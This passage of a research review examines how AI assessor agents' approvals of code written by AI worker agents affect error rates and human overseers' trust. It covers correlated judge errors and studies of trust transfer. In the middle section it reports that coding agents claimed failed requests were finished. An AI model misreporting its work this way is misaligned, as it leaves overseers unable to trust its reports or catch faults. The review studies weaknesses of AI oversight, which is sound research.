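| GPT-5.6 | 55% | 42% | 9.4% | 64% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 40% | 58% | 9.7% | 50% |

With Opus 5.5 as the assessor agent, a drop in the overseer's catch rate from 80% to 70% would already do harm. With GPT-6 Astra, the catch rate could fall further before doing harm, but only because Astra rejects so many changes. It would send back about 526 of the 900 sound changes, and a program that rejected 60% of changes at random would have the same break-even point.

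All of this assumes that the worker agent repairs whatever the assessor agent rejects. In Cuadron and Gupta's experiments, models repaired between a third and a half of their faulty submissions in one round when an accurate outside check told them only that verification had failed. If half of the 70 rejected changes in the invented example stay faulty and reach the overseer after a second attempt, the overseer faces 65 faulty changes instead of 30, and the break-even catch rate rises from 33% to 69%. One round of feedback that named the failing tests achieved about as much as three rounds of bare rejection. When sound work was wrongly rejected, about 98% of the unnecessary repair rounds left the code still passing.

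The calculation also depends on the surviving faults being as easy to catch as any others. An assessor agent may well remove the obvious ones and leave the subtle ones. In the extreme case, all 70 faults it rejects are among the 80 that the overseer would have caught anyway. The remaining 30 are then the 20 that the overseer always misses and 10 that they would catch. An overseer who is as careful as ever now catches only a third of what arrives, and the same 20 faults slip through as with no assessor agent. One third is still the break-even catch rate, so if the overseer reads any less closely, more than 20 faults slip through.

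*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on where real reviewers fall between these cases. It traced 1,000 real bugs in open-source projects back to the changes that introduced them. Human reviewers had caught half of the bugs before the change was final, and the other half came to light later. The best AI reviewer, running on Claude Opus 5, found 79.6% of the bugs that people had caught and 64.2% of those they had missed.

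So people had caught about 36% of the bugs the AI reviewer missed, compared with 50% of all the bugs. If the invented overseer's catch rate fell in the same proportion, from 80% to about 58%, the overseer would miss roughly 13 faults instead of 6. They would then reach the break-even point after losing less than half of their usual catch rate, compared with nearly 60% in the simpler calculation. This adjustment is only rough, because the even split results from how Yang and colleagues built the collection, and the human reviewers were not reading work that this agent had approved.

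Some faults that survive an AI's review may be ones that people are good at noticing. In *PROBE*, Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026) had AI agents search 20 code repositories for bugs, and compared their findings with 2,457 bugs that the maintainers fixed over the following 18 months. Wrong arithmetic or comparisons made up 19% of the agents' findings but 10% of the maintainers' fixes. Failures to handle a type of input that the program was supposed to support made up 8% of the findings and 18% of the fixes. The bugs that the maintainers fixed were also more likely to show up only in a particular environment or when someone looked at the output. This is only modestly reassuring, because an overseer who only reads an approved change won't see what happens when somebody uses the program.

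### Adding a second assessor

How much a second agent's approval adds depends on how often the two agents make the same errors. Suppose another assessor agent with the same error rates reviews the same 1,000 changes. If its errors are independent of the first agent's, both agents approve 9 of the faulty changes and about 812 of the sound ones, so 1.1% of the changes they both approve are faulty. If the two agents make identical errors, the second approves the same 885 changes as the first, and the faulty share stays at 3.4%.

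Errors that two judges tend to make on the same items are shared errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the exact formula for the cases in between. Applied to two assessor agents with false pass rates f₁ and f₂, it is

P(both approve a faulty change) = f₁f₂ + ρ√(f₁(1 − f₁) × f₂(1 − f₂))

The first term is what independent errors would produce, and the second is what shared errors add. Here ρ is the correlation between the two agents' errors on faulty work, which is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they err on exactly the same items. The next table uses the invented error rates and assumes the same correlation for errors on sound changes.

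| Correlation between errors | Faulty changes that both approve | Share of jointly approved work that is faulty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.0 | 1.1% |
| 0.2 | 13.2 | 1.6% |
| 0.4 | 17.4 | 2.1% |
| 0.6 | 21.6 | 2.5% |
| 1 | 30.0 | 3.4% |

*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that AI code review, in practice, provides little evidence that code is correct. Without an outside specification, an AI reviewer can only check the code against itself, and it is likely to share the blind spots of the model that wrote the code. The argument is plausible, but how far it holds needs to be measured.

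### How often models err together

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models make the same mistakes. It used multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, one with 349 models and 12,032 questions and the other with 71 models and 14,042 questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first leaderboard and 60% on the second. Picking wrong answers at random would have produced matches 13% and 33% of the time. More accurate models were more likely to give the same wrong answer when both were wrong, even if they came from different companies.

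Random picking is an easy baseline to exceed, because anyone would find some wrong answers more tempting than others. The measure also covers only cases where both models are wrong, but an overseer with two approvals needs to know how often both are wrong.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, corrected for the agreement that accuracy alone produces. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions even if their errors are unrelated. The measure is

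(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

where a value of 0 means that the models agree no more than independent models of the same accuracy would. Among 130 models, similarity rose with capability, and this held when the comparison included only models from different developers.

In the same study, nine models marked free-text answers from 39 others as right or wrong, without an answer key. This is closer to endorsement than most of the evidence, because one model was assessing another's output. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For instance, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice versions of the questions, 51% to 41%.

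Later work converts these correlations into a number of effective votes. If k judges have an average error correlation of ρ, their votes carry about as much information as k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent votes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their average error correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones. They were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items and wrong on 9.1% of those, whereas independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02%. An overseer who treated the nine approvals as independent checks would therefore greatly underestimate the chance of error.

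Part of that error rate may come from the test items, because some of the sentences were ambiguous and the right answer was whatever most of 100 people chose. But even on items where at least 80% of the people agreed, the nine judges were worth only 2.7 independent votes.

More accurate judges can still make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models which of two answers was better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91 to 93% of the time on one set of 400 pairs, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Their three votes provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent votes. Adding more independent judges helps only if they are accurate enough. When Hossain and colleagues added five weaker models to a panel of six leading ones, the effective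 number of votes doubled, from 1.9 to 3.8, but the larger panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models from different companies by themselves.

Developers often try to get independence by choosing models from different companies, with mixed results. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 judge configurations to check product labels, the error correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. In Kohli's study the gap was only about 0.05, and the three most correlated pairs each combined models from different families. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models by reading their internal activity instead of their written answers. Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method of reading the activity,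 that share rose slightly. This happens because lower correlation shrinks only the second term of the formula, while the models' individual error rates still determine the first.

A different kind of judge may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that the errors of language models and specialised decision models are correlated.

The main evidence on the other side comes from *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026). When Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 checked coding agents' work against lists of requirements, their errors overlapped by only 20.6% on average. For research tasks the overlap was 16.1%. GPT-5.4 tended to be strict and the other two permissive, much like the GPT and Claude reviewers in Cuadron and Gupta's study. But errors with this little overlap can still be correlated. If overlap means the errors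 two judges share divided by all the errors either makes, then two judges who are each wrong 10% of the time would overlap by about 5% by chance, and an overlap of 16% would correspond to a correlation of roughly 0.2.

Paina and colleagues found direct evidence that models miss the same bugs in code. They ran one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, nine times on the same repositories. Other models found 87% of the bugs that Luna found every time, but only 5% of those it never found. But Luna's findings overlapped only partly from one run to the next, so even two copies of one model can report different bugs.

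Correlations of 0.2 to 0.6 therefore seem a reasonable working range. In the invented example, they would leave 1.6 to 2.5% of the work that both assessors approved faulty. A second assessor agent still helps, but much less than it would if the two were independent, which would leave 1.1% faulty. Most of these studies had models judge fixed items separately, and the correlation could be higher when one model judges work that another has just produced.

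### Vouching for the agent instead of the work

A general endorsement of the worker agent, such as "About 90% of this agent's changes are sound," gives only p, the prior probability in Bayes' rule that a change is sound. That estimate applies only to the kind of work in the agent's record.

Suppose the worker agent moves from small fixes, where 10% of its changes are faulty, to redesigning a payment system, where 30% are. The general endorsement still implies a 10% fault rate. An approval of the specific change, with the same false pass rate as before, would lower the chance of a fault from 30% to 11.9%. That is much worse than the 3.4% for approved small fixes, but the approval is based on an examination of the new code.

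A worker agent's reliability can also change without any visible change of task. Cuadron and Gupta gave agents chains of 20 requests on one codebase, each building on the results of the last. Claude Opus 5 completed 95.8% of requests when no earlier request was still failing, but 61.1% when three or more were. Some of that drop reflects harder requests. But the agents had reported the failed work as finished, so a track record based on their own reports would have shown no failures while the risk was rising.

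A specific approval also loses value when the assessor agent is judging an unfamiliar kind of work. The three leading judges in Hossain and colleagues' study averaged 92% accuracy on the first set of comparisons and 71% on a set about safety. Yang and colleagues found that AI reviewers' performance dropped by up to 25.5% on a large company's private code, where more of the bugs took knowledge of the wider project to spot. The reviewers also missed more bugs in large changes and in changes that were themselves bug fixes. When a worker agent moves to a new kind of task, p and f may therefore both rise, though its approvals will look the same to the overseer.

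## How another party's report changes a person's trust in a machine

Most overseers don't know their assessor agent's false pass rate, and few would apply Bayes' rule if they did. They have an impression of the worker agent, which each report about it may shift. *Human-AI Teaming* (National Academies, 2022) says that the social side of trust, including reputation and gossip, may become more prominent as AI systems gain autonomy. However, its model of trust covers only two parties at a time, while an endorsement involves the overseer, the assessor and the worker.

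Another machine can change a person's trust in the worker agent through an explicit report, such as an approval or a score, or through spillover. In spillover, someone who has seen one machine do well comes to trust a different machine more, without being told anything about it. Both could affect an overseer who sees "approved" beside a code change. The approval is a report about the change, and the overseer's good opinion of the reviewing agent may also increase their trust in the coding agent.

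### A model of trust that includes reports

Guo, Yang and Shi (2023), in *Enabling Team of Teams*, proposed the Trust Inference and Propagation (TIP) model for teams of several people and several robots. They had introduced it a few months earlier in *TIP* (2023). The model treats a person's trust in a robot as a number between 0 and 1, which depends on two running totals. The total α stands for good experience of the robot and β for bad experience, and their starting values reflect what the person thought before using it. Expected trust is

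t = α / (α + β)

People asked the same question twice may give slightly different ratings, so the model treats each stated rating as a random draw from a beta distribution (a probability curve over the numbers from 0 to 1) with average t. The curve gets narrower as the two totals grow.

Using the robot adds to the totals directly. After round k,

αₖ = αₖ₋₁ + g₊ × pₖ

βₖ = βₖ₋₁ + g₋ × qₖ

Here pₖ and qₖ measure the robot's success and failure in that round. The positive numbers g₊ and g₋ set how much success and failure count for this person, so g₋ is large for someone whose trust drops sharply after a failure.

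When a teammate reports how much they trust the robot, the update is

αₖ = αₖ₋₁ + h₊ × w × max(0, r − tₖ₋₁)

βₖ = βₖ₋₁ + h₋ × w × max(0, tₖ₋₁ − r)

The teammate's reported trust in the robot is r, and tₖ₋₁ is the person's own trust before the report. The person's trust in the teammate is w, also between 0 and 1. The positive numbers h₊ and h₋ set how strongly this person responds to favourable and unfavourable reports. max(0, …) equals the difference inside it when positive and zero otherwise, so a report above the person's own trust adds to α, and a report below it adds to β.

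Suppose a person starts with α = 6 and β = 4, so t is 0.60, and both h₊ and h₋ are 5. A teammate whom the person trusts at 0.8 reports trust of 0.9 in the robot. The report is 0.3 higher than the person's own trust, so α rises by 5 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 1.2. The new trust is 7.2 / 11.2, or about 0.643. The table shows this case and four variations, all with invented numbers.

| Starting totals (α, β) | Trust in teammate | Teammate's report | Change | New trust in robot |
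|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 4 | 0.8 | 0.9 | α + 1.2 | 0.643 |
| 6, 4 | 0.4 | 0.9 | α + 0.6 | 0.623 |
| 6, 4 | 0.8 | 0.3 | β + 1.2 | 0.536 |
| 6, 4 | 0.8 | 0.6 | none | 0.600 |
| 60, 40 | 0.8 | 0.9 | α + 1.2 | 0.605 |

The unfavourable report moves trust further than the equally distant favourable one, even though h₊ and h₋ are the same. This happens whenever α is larger than β, because adding to the smaller total changes the ratio more. In the last row, the person has ten times as much experience, and the same report hardly changes their trust.

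The model is an odd guide to how people should update their trust. A teammate who independently reaches the same view should make a careful person surer of it, but in the fourth row nothing changes, not even the width of the curve. The model also counts a repeated report as new experience. If the teammate in the first row repeats the report of 0.9, trust rises again, from 0.643 to 0.673, even if the teammate hasn't used the robot in the meantime. These properties may still describe people accurately, since hearing the same opinion twice can sway them.

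Guo, Yang and Shi tested the TIP model on 30 people in 15 pairs. Each pair did a search and detection task with two drones, so participants could base their trust in a drone on their own work with it and on what their teammate reported. TIP matched the participants' trust ratings significantly more closely than a baseline model that used only direct experience.

Some improvement was expected because TIP becomes the baseline when h₊ and h₋ are set to zero, so it can't fit worse when both models are fitted to the same ratings. The significant gap is evidence that reports affected these people's trust. It's weaker evidence for the particular way TIP weighs reports, because the baseline ignores them. Comparing TIP with a model that gave every teammate's report the same weight would have tested the weighting more directly.

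*You, Me, and the AI* (2025) provides better support for the weighting through an online experiment and an observational study with real incentives. In both, a human teammate's trust in an AI strongly predicted the participant's trust in it. The link disappeared when participants considered the teammate less trustworthy, as TIP would predict for a small w. In the observational study, two people could also agree about an AI because both had watched it perform, but that wouldn't easily explain why their agreement depended on how trustworthy the participant considered the teammate.

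The informants in the TIP experiment and in *You, Me, and the AI* were people. The equations could also be applied to an AI's endorsement, with w standing for the overseer's trust in the assessor agent, but neither study measured whether people give a machine's report the same weight as a colleague's.

### Reports and first-hand experience

The last row of the table implies that reports lose their influence as a person gains experience. In a relevant experiment, *The Development of Overtrust* (Ullrich, Butz and Diefenbach, 2021) asked 110 people to imagine going on a 28-day safari while a robot at home fed their cat. Every day, participants chose between a day trip out of phone contact and a dull drive to a village, where they could check whether the robot had fed the cat. The cat could survive two and a half days without food. The robot worked perfectly until the fourth week, when it failed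 on three days in a row.

Before the safari began, participants read either enthusiastic or disappointed customer reviews of the robot. They also watched a video in which the robot prepared food either correctly or badly. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the four combinations of reviews and video.

| | Before | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average trust (0 to 10) | 5.0 | 7.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 | 3.4 |
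| Average checks in the week | – | 3.2 | 2.6 | 2.3 | 2.6 |

Trust rose fastest in the first week, and checking declined until the robot failed. Checking every second day, or three to four times a week, would have kept the cat safe. Participants checked about that often at first, then less often, and 64 of the 110 cats died. This is over-reliance in a fairly strict sense, because participants knew how long the cat could last and could have timed their checks accordingly.

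Just after reading the reviews, participants given good ones rated their trust at 4.35 on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.40 for those given bad ones. After they had also seen the video, the gap was only 5.3 to 4.7 on the longer scale used in the table, and it disappeared within a week of using the robot. The video had a larger initial effect, 6.5 compared with 3.5, and a slight effect remained in the third week.

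Neither reviews nor video had a statistically significant effect on how often people checked or how many cats died. The effect of reviews on checking was close to the usual threshold (p of about 0.053), so a modest effect remains possible. The cat died for 61% of people who read good reviews and 55% of those who read bad ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Good reviews also made the robot's eventual failure more damaging to trust. At the end of the fourth week, participants who had read them trusted the robot less than the others did (2.98 compared with 3.87). They may have been more disappointed because the robot fell further short of what the reviews had led them to expect.

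Reports could matter more to an overseer than they did in this experiment. Participants read the reviews once, before using the robot, whereas an assessor agent attaches a new verdict to every change. Participants could also easily judge the robot's results on the days they checked, because they could see whether the cat had eaten. A programmer who merges a subtle security hole may not learn of it for months. Until then, the programmer sees good results from the coding agent and approvals that match them. The reviews also came from human customers, so the experiment covers second-hand trust but not endorsement by a machine.

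In *Understanding the processes of trust and distrust contagion in Human–AI Teams*, Duan, Zhou and colleagues (2025) studied something closer to endorsement by a machine. In three-member teams, a human or an AI teammate spread either trust or distrust about an AI teammate, and the researchers then interviewed 36 participants. A spreader whom people considered trustworthy could cause trust or distrust to spread more widely in the team through various social and cognitive processes. Interviews can show how people made sense of such a report, but they can't measure how much it changed anyone's trust or how many faults people then missed.

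In a separate laboratory experiment, Duan and co-authors linked two teams, each with two people and one AI, on simulated reconnaissance flights. Distrust of an AI teammate spread more easily than trust, both within a team and between teams. People formed their view of their own team's AI mainly by working with it, while negative word of mouth more easily swayed their opinion of the other team's AI. Participants also trusted the source of an opinion more when that source was on their own team. The experiment had only 40 people, in ten pairs of linked teams.

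If AI assessor agents have the same effect, a rejection will lower the overseer's opinion of a worker agent more than an approval raises it. A single rejection would then stand out among many approvals. But an overseer who sees only changes that passed review gets no such warning, because rejections go back to the worker agent.

### Spillover between machines

Trust can transfer without a report. In earlier experiments by Soh and colleagues, people who saw a robot succeed at one task trusted the same robot more at another, especially when the tasks were similar. Okuoka, Enami and colleagues (2022) asked in *Multi-device trust transfer* whether trust would also transfer to a different machine.

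The researchers recruited 600 people online and showed them an animation of a small self-driving car parking successfully. Before and after the clip, half the participants rated a self-driving truck that would also have to park, and the other half rated a drone that would carry luggage across a city. Participants judged whether the device could be trusted in general and whether it would succeed at its task.

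The experiment also varied who seemed to be in control. Some participants saw only the devices. Others saw a different animated character floating above each device, each with its own name, colour and voice. The rest saw a single character operate the car and then move to the second device. With two types of device and three arrangements of characters, there were six groups of 100.

In every group, both ratings of the second device rose after people watched the car park itself. They rose about as much for the drone as for the truck, perhaps because people regarded both simply as automatic driving. One participant, for example, said the drone would probably work well too because the parking had gone smoothly.

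General trust in the second device rose slightly less when each device had its own character than when a single character moved between them. Neither arrangement differed significantly from having no characters, and ratings of whether the second device would succeed at its task showed no difference. The study is only modest evidence that separate identities limit spillover. Still, it raises a doubt about products that present the coding agent and the reviewing agent under one name, since a good opinion of the reviewer might pass more easily to the coder.

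The main result has weaknesses too. Every participant watched a success, so there was no comparison group to show how much ratings would rise just from answering the same questions twice. The study also doesn't show whether a failure would carry over to the second device in the same way. The researchers didn't check whether participants had noticed that the second device was a different machine.

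In *Investigating Cross-Agent Trust Transfer* (Hei, Gioumatzidou et al., 2026), participants worked through three drawing tasks with two robots. NAO, a small humanoid, suggested what to do, and a Franka robotic arm carried it out. The researchers varied whether NAO's advice was accurate and whether the arm was reliable.

Accurate advice from the robot NAO raised people's trust in both NAO and the robot arm. Inaccurate advice from NAO did not change their trust in the arm. The arm's reliability had no significant effect on how much people followed NAO's suggestions. When both robots performed poorly, people were less satisfied, relied on them less and took longer to decide.

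NAO's advice was about the drawing, not the arm, so the extra trust in the arm looks like spillover. But the explanation may be more ordinary, since good advice probably led to better drawings and people may have given the arm some of the credit. Repeating the experiment with advice that had no effect on the drawing would distinguish between the two explanations.

Duan and co-authors, by contrast, found that distrust spread more easily than trust. Perhaps distrust spreads easily by word of mouth because a bad report identifies the machine to watch, whereas a silent failure gives people no reason to suspect the machine beside it. If so, both routes would serve overseers badly. An assessor agent that performs well would improve the worker agent's reputation, and one that performs badly would leave it intact. But the tasks differed in so many ways that the contrast could easily come from something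 else, and nobody seems to have compared the two routes in a single experiment.

How one machine treats another can matter even when their performance is the same. In *From One to Another* (Tan, Reig and colleagues, 2019), a large humanoid robot acted as a receptionist and summoned a wheeled robot, which could only move and beep, to guide the visitor. The receptionist spoke to the visitor on the guide's behalf in one version, gave the guide a plain order in another, and greeted the guide, asked politely and thanked it in the third. Each of the 36 participants with valid sessions saw all three versions, with what appeared to be three different guides.

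Although the guide behaved the same way each time, participants rated it as warmer when the receptionist was polite to it (3.45 on a nine-point scale) than when the receptionist spoke on its behalf (2.67). They also found it more likable (5.04 compared with 3.99). When asked which guide they would want to use, 24 of the 36 participants chose the one the receptionist had treated politely.

Trust in the guide did not change significantly. It averaged 6.0 out of 7, which left little room for an increase. Everyone had already followed a guide successfully in a practice run, and in the main trials participants only followed it to the laboratory door, so they never had to depend on it to find a room. The study shows an effect on liking and preference, but leaves open whether politeness between machines changes trust when that trust is less firmly established.

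Tan and colleagues also varied whether the receptionist said aloud what it was passing on. Participants who heard nothing about the exchange later rated the guides' competence at 5.32 out of 7, compared with 6.28 among those who heard the request repeated and 6.25 among those who heard that the receptionist had sent it. A visible handover may make a machine seem more capable. In a software team, a friendly exchange between two agents in the comments on a code change could likewise make them seem more capable to the overseer, even if neither had tested anything.

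### Can trust pass along a chain?

If A trusts B, and B trusts C, it can seem that A should trust C. An overseer reasons this way when they trust a coding agent because a reviewing agent they trust rates it highly. TIP describes people doing something similar, since a person's trust in a teammate, w, determines how much the teammate's opinion counts.

The step is sound only if B is a good judge of C, which is a different ability from doing its own work well. The overseer may trust the reviewing agent because the code it writes nearly always works, but the value of its approval depends on its error rates as a reviewer, not its record as an author. The models in Cuadron and Gupta's study both wrote and reviewed code, and even the best reviewer among them approved most of the faulty versions. Conversely, an ordinary test-running program can't write code, but it judges very reliably whether a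 change passes the tests.

TIP uses a single number for trust in a teammate, so it doesn't distinguish between a good drone operator and a good judge of drones. This simplification may often work for people, because someone who uses a tool every day tends to learn its faults. An overseer has less reason to assume that an AI model chosen for its skill at writing code is also a good judge of other AI agents.

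Even an assessor agent with good judgment can give a favourable report that the overseer shouldn't adopt. The agent may apply a different standard from the overseer's. If its task was to confirm that the tests pass, it can rightly approve a change that is too slow for customers to use. It may also have no information that the overseer lacks. If both have seen the same record of the coding agent's last hundred changes, and the assessor agent concludes from it that the coding agent is reliable, an overseer who becomes more confident because of that conclusion is counting the record twice.

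Long chains lose a lot of information. Suppose, as in the earlier invented example, that 10% of changes are faulty and that a good reviewing agent approves 30% of the faulty changes and 95% of the sound ones. A useless agent approves 95% of both. The overseer thinks the team's reviewer is equally likely to be either kind. For the overseer, a faulty change therefore has a 62.5% chance of being approved, and an approval lowers the chance of a fault from 10% to 6.8%.

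Suppose a third agent now vouches for the reviewing agent, and that it vouches for 80% of good reviewers and 40% of useless ones. The probability that the reviewer is good rises from one half to two thirds, because 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.4) = 0.67. The average false pass rate falls to about 52%, and the chance of a fault in an approved change falls from 6.8% to 5.7%. If the overseer knew for certain that the reviewer was good, that chance would be 3.4%. The recommendation therefore lowers the chance of a fault by only about a third as much as certainty would, even though the third agent is twice as likely to vouch for a good reviewer as for a useless one.

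The overseer could learn more by testing the reviewer on five faulty changes whose faults the overseer already knows. A good reviewer is about 270 times as likely as a useless one to reject three and approve two. If the reviewer does this, and the five faults are typical of those it will meet, the overseer can be more than 99% sure that it is good, and its approval again lowers the chance of a fault to about 3.4%.

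## When a second AI agrees or disagrees with the first

Few overseers test their reviewing agent on faults they already know about. Most see only whether a second AI agrees with the first. No published experiment appears to have tested the effect of this agreement directly, by randomly varying whether the second AI vouches for the first and counting how many of the first AI's mistakes people then let through.

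Some studies come close to testing how one AI's assessment of another affects people's trust. In the drawing experiment by Hei and colleagues, good advice from one robot raised people's trust in a robot arm, but the adviser never commented on the arm. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) gave people one AI's fact-checks of sentences written by another, but each check covered a single sentence, not the trustworthiness of the AI that wrote it.

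An AI's agreement can make a human adviser more convincing. In an experiment described by Penn State, 135 American adults had an online therapy session with "Dr. Alex", who recommended cognitive behavioural therapy. An AI assistant then agreed or disagreed with the recommendation. Agreement raised participants' confidence in the recommendation, while disagreement made the medical question seem more uncertain and the doctor seem lazier. Participants gave only their opinions, and the experiment did not measure whether anyone checked the advice.

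Two larger studies measured decisions, and their results seem to conflict. *Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024) found that people were no more likely to follow an AI when a second opinion matched its answer. *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) found that people often gave up right answers when three AIs agreed on a different one. Both studies tested second opinions, so no adviser saw or judged another's work.

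### A second opinion on every decision

Lu and colleagues asked people to decide whether each of 20 film reviews was positive or negative. Each review appeared with an AI's answer, which was right for 15 reviews and wrong for 5. Participants did not give their own answer before seeing the AI's, so the researchers could not calculate RAIR or RSR. They measured over-reliance and under-reliance from the final answers alone.

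The researchers preregistered all three experiments, which means they fixed their main analyses in advance. In the first, with 428 people, one group saw only the AI's answer. Three other groups also saw the answer of a crowd worker who had judged the reviews independently. The researchers picked workers who had agreed with the AI on about 77%, 50% or 30% of the reviews.

Second opinions reduced over-reliance in all three groups, most where the workers usually disagreed with the AI. They also increased under-reliance in all three, and accuracy did not change significantly. Where the workers usually agreed with the AI, over-reliance fell by about 12 percentage points and under-reliance rose by about 6. The AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, so people accepted 0.6 fewer wrong answers and rejected 0.9 more right ones per 20 reviews. If both effects stayed the same size, these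 second opinions would improve accuracy only when the AI was right less than about two thirds of the time.

Lu and colleagues also estimated how people responded to agreement and disagreement on individual reviews. The table shows their estimates converted into the chance that a typical participant who usually agreed with the AI followed it on a typical review.

| | No second opinion | Second opinion agrees | Second opinion disagrees |
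|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 87% | 83% | 67% |
| AI wrong | 79% | 71% | 55% |

A second opinion that disagreed with the AI cut reliance on it by 20 points when the AI was right and by 24 when it was wrong, so disagreement did little to help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Agreement did not raise reliance in either case. When the AI was wrong, people followed it significantly less even if the second opinion agreed with it.

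Lu and colleagues suspect that people used the overall rate of agreement as a rough guide to the AI's accuracy. Someone who has seen the AI contradicted on several reviews may trust it less on the next one, even if the second opinion agrees with it. People in the comparison group never saw the AI contradicted, which could explain why they relied on it most.

The second advisers also gave rather poor advice. One can calculate how useful each group's answers were from how often its workers agreed with the AI when it was right and when it was wrong.

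| How often the workers agreed with the AI | Workers' own accuracy | AI right when they agreed | AI right when they disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 77% | 72% | 80% | 57% |
| 50% | 52% | 77% | 73% |
| 30% | 42% | 78% | 74% |

The AI was right on 75% of the reviews overall, so objections from the workers who usually disagreed with it carried almost no information. Yet over-reliance fell most in that group. An assessor agent that objected at random might reduce over-reliance in much the same way. A fall in over-reliance is therefore weak evidence that people are checking better, unless under-reliance stays the same.

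Participants can't have checked the reviews very closely, since the reviews came to at least 5,600 words and the median participant finished the whole experiment in 176 seconds. People spent slightly longer on each review when the second adviser agreed with the AI half the time or less, but not when it usually agreed. An overseer hurrying through a long queue may behave similarly, but one who reads the work properly has more evidence than the two answers and might respond differently.

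### Does it matter whether the second opinion comes from an AI?

In the second experiment, 516 people judged the same reviews. The researchers told some that the second opinions came from another crowd worker, and others that they came from another AI trained with a different algorithm. The stated source had no significant main effect on reliance. With either label, second opinions lowered overall reliance and raised under-reliance.

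Over-reliance fell significantly in three of the four groups that saw second opinions. The exception was the group whose second adviser was supposedly an AI and usually agreed with the first. People in that group were also significantly less accurate than those who saw no second opinion. The result is worrying because this group is the study's closest match to an overseer whose reviewing agent approves most changes. But it does not show that agreement from an AI is worse than agreement from a person. Over-reliance can fall by nearly the same amount in two groups and the fall be statistically significant in only one, and the interaction between the source and the rate of agreement was not significant.

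Other results from this experiment are hard to explain. When the supposed second AI usually disagreed with the first, the estimates imply that a typical participant followed a correct first AI 55% of the time if the second agreed with it, and 70% if the second disagreed. Anyone weighing both answers should follow the first AI more often when the second agrees. Perhaps participants had stopped trusting the first AI altogether, or perhaps many were answering carelessly, as the median time of 206 seconds might suggest.

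The opinions labelled "AI" were also the crowd workers' judgements. This was a sensible way to test the label, because it let Lu and colleagues change the stated source while keeping the answers the same. But two real AIs may share more errors than an AI and a person do. The workers who usually agreed with the AI backed it on 60% of the reviews it got wrong. A second AI that backed it on 80% of them would disagree on 20% instead of 40%, giving people half as many warnings.

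### Second opinions on request

If people see too many objections to correct answers, one remedy is to show a second opinion only when they ask for it. In their third experiment, Lu and colleagues tried this with 336 people, who could press a button to see a crowd worker's answer. The answer came either from workers who usually agreed with the AI or from workers who usually disagreed.

Across all participants, having a button to request a second opinion increased under-reliance and did not significantly reduce over-reliance. But only 31 people (34%) in one group and 44 (39%) in the other ever pressed it.

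The researchers then matched those who asked with people who had no button but were similar in education, programming knowledge and other characteristics. Among the 31 whose second adviser usually agreed with the AI, over-reliance was 47%, compared with 61% for their matches. Under-reliance did not rise significantly. Accuracy was 73%, compared with 69%, a difference that could be due to chance. Among the 44 whose adviser usually disagreed, over-reliance fell but under-reliance rose, as in the earlier experiments.

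Lu and colleagues suggest that letting people request a second opinion helps because they ask for one more often when the first AI is wrong. The evidence for that is thin. In the group with the better result, people who requested at least one second opinion did so on 51% of the reviews the first AI got wrong and 47% of those it got right. Across both groups, the difference was not statistically significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.086).

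The matched comparison was exploratory, and matching can't remove every difference between people who ask for help and people who don't. Those who pressed the button may have been more willing to doubt the AI. I think the 14-point fall in over-reliance justifies a larger experiment, but it doesn't yet justify withholding a reviewing agent's verdict from overseers until they press a button. In a real queue, the overseers who most need a second opinion might never ask for one.

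### Panels of three and five AIs

Tsuchiya and Baba recruited 348 people through a Japanese crowdsourcing site. Each made 50 predictions from short profiles. Some predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, some whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, and some whether a speed dater would want to meet their partner again. They answered before and after seeing advice from one, three or five AIs.

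Each AI was a decision tree, a simple program that reaches an answer through a series of questions about the profile. Each was right on 35 of the 50 cases (70%), while participants averaged 64% before seeing any advice. GPT-4o turned each tree's main reasons into a short explanation. Participants had to identify the features each explanation mentioned, so they couldn't easily skip the advice.

Using three AIs instead of one improved accuracy in two of the three tasks. In the income task, average accuracy was 73.7% with three AIs and 70.6% with one. In the dating task, median accuracy was 68% with three and 64% with one. There was no significant difference between three and one in the recidivism task, and five AIs were not significantly better than one in any task.

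When the AIs disagreed, Tsuchiya and Baba measured reliance on the majority's answer. The next table gives RAIR (how often people switched to a right answer) and RSR (how often they kept a right answer despite wrong advice). The single-AI figures come from separate groups of participants.

| Task | Measure | One AI | Three AIs, unanimous | Three AIs, one dissenting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | RAIR | 0.59 | 0.90 | 0.46 |
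| Income | RSR | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.60 |
| Recidivism | RAIR | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.31 |
| Recidivism | RSR | 0.73 | 0.42 | 0.75 |
| Dating | RAIR | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.37 |
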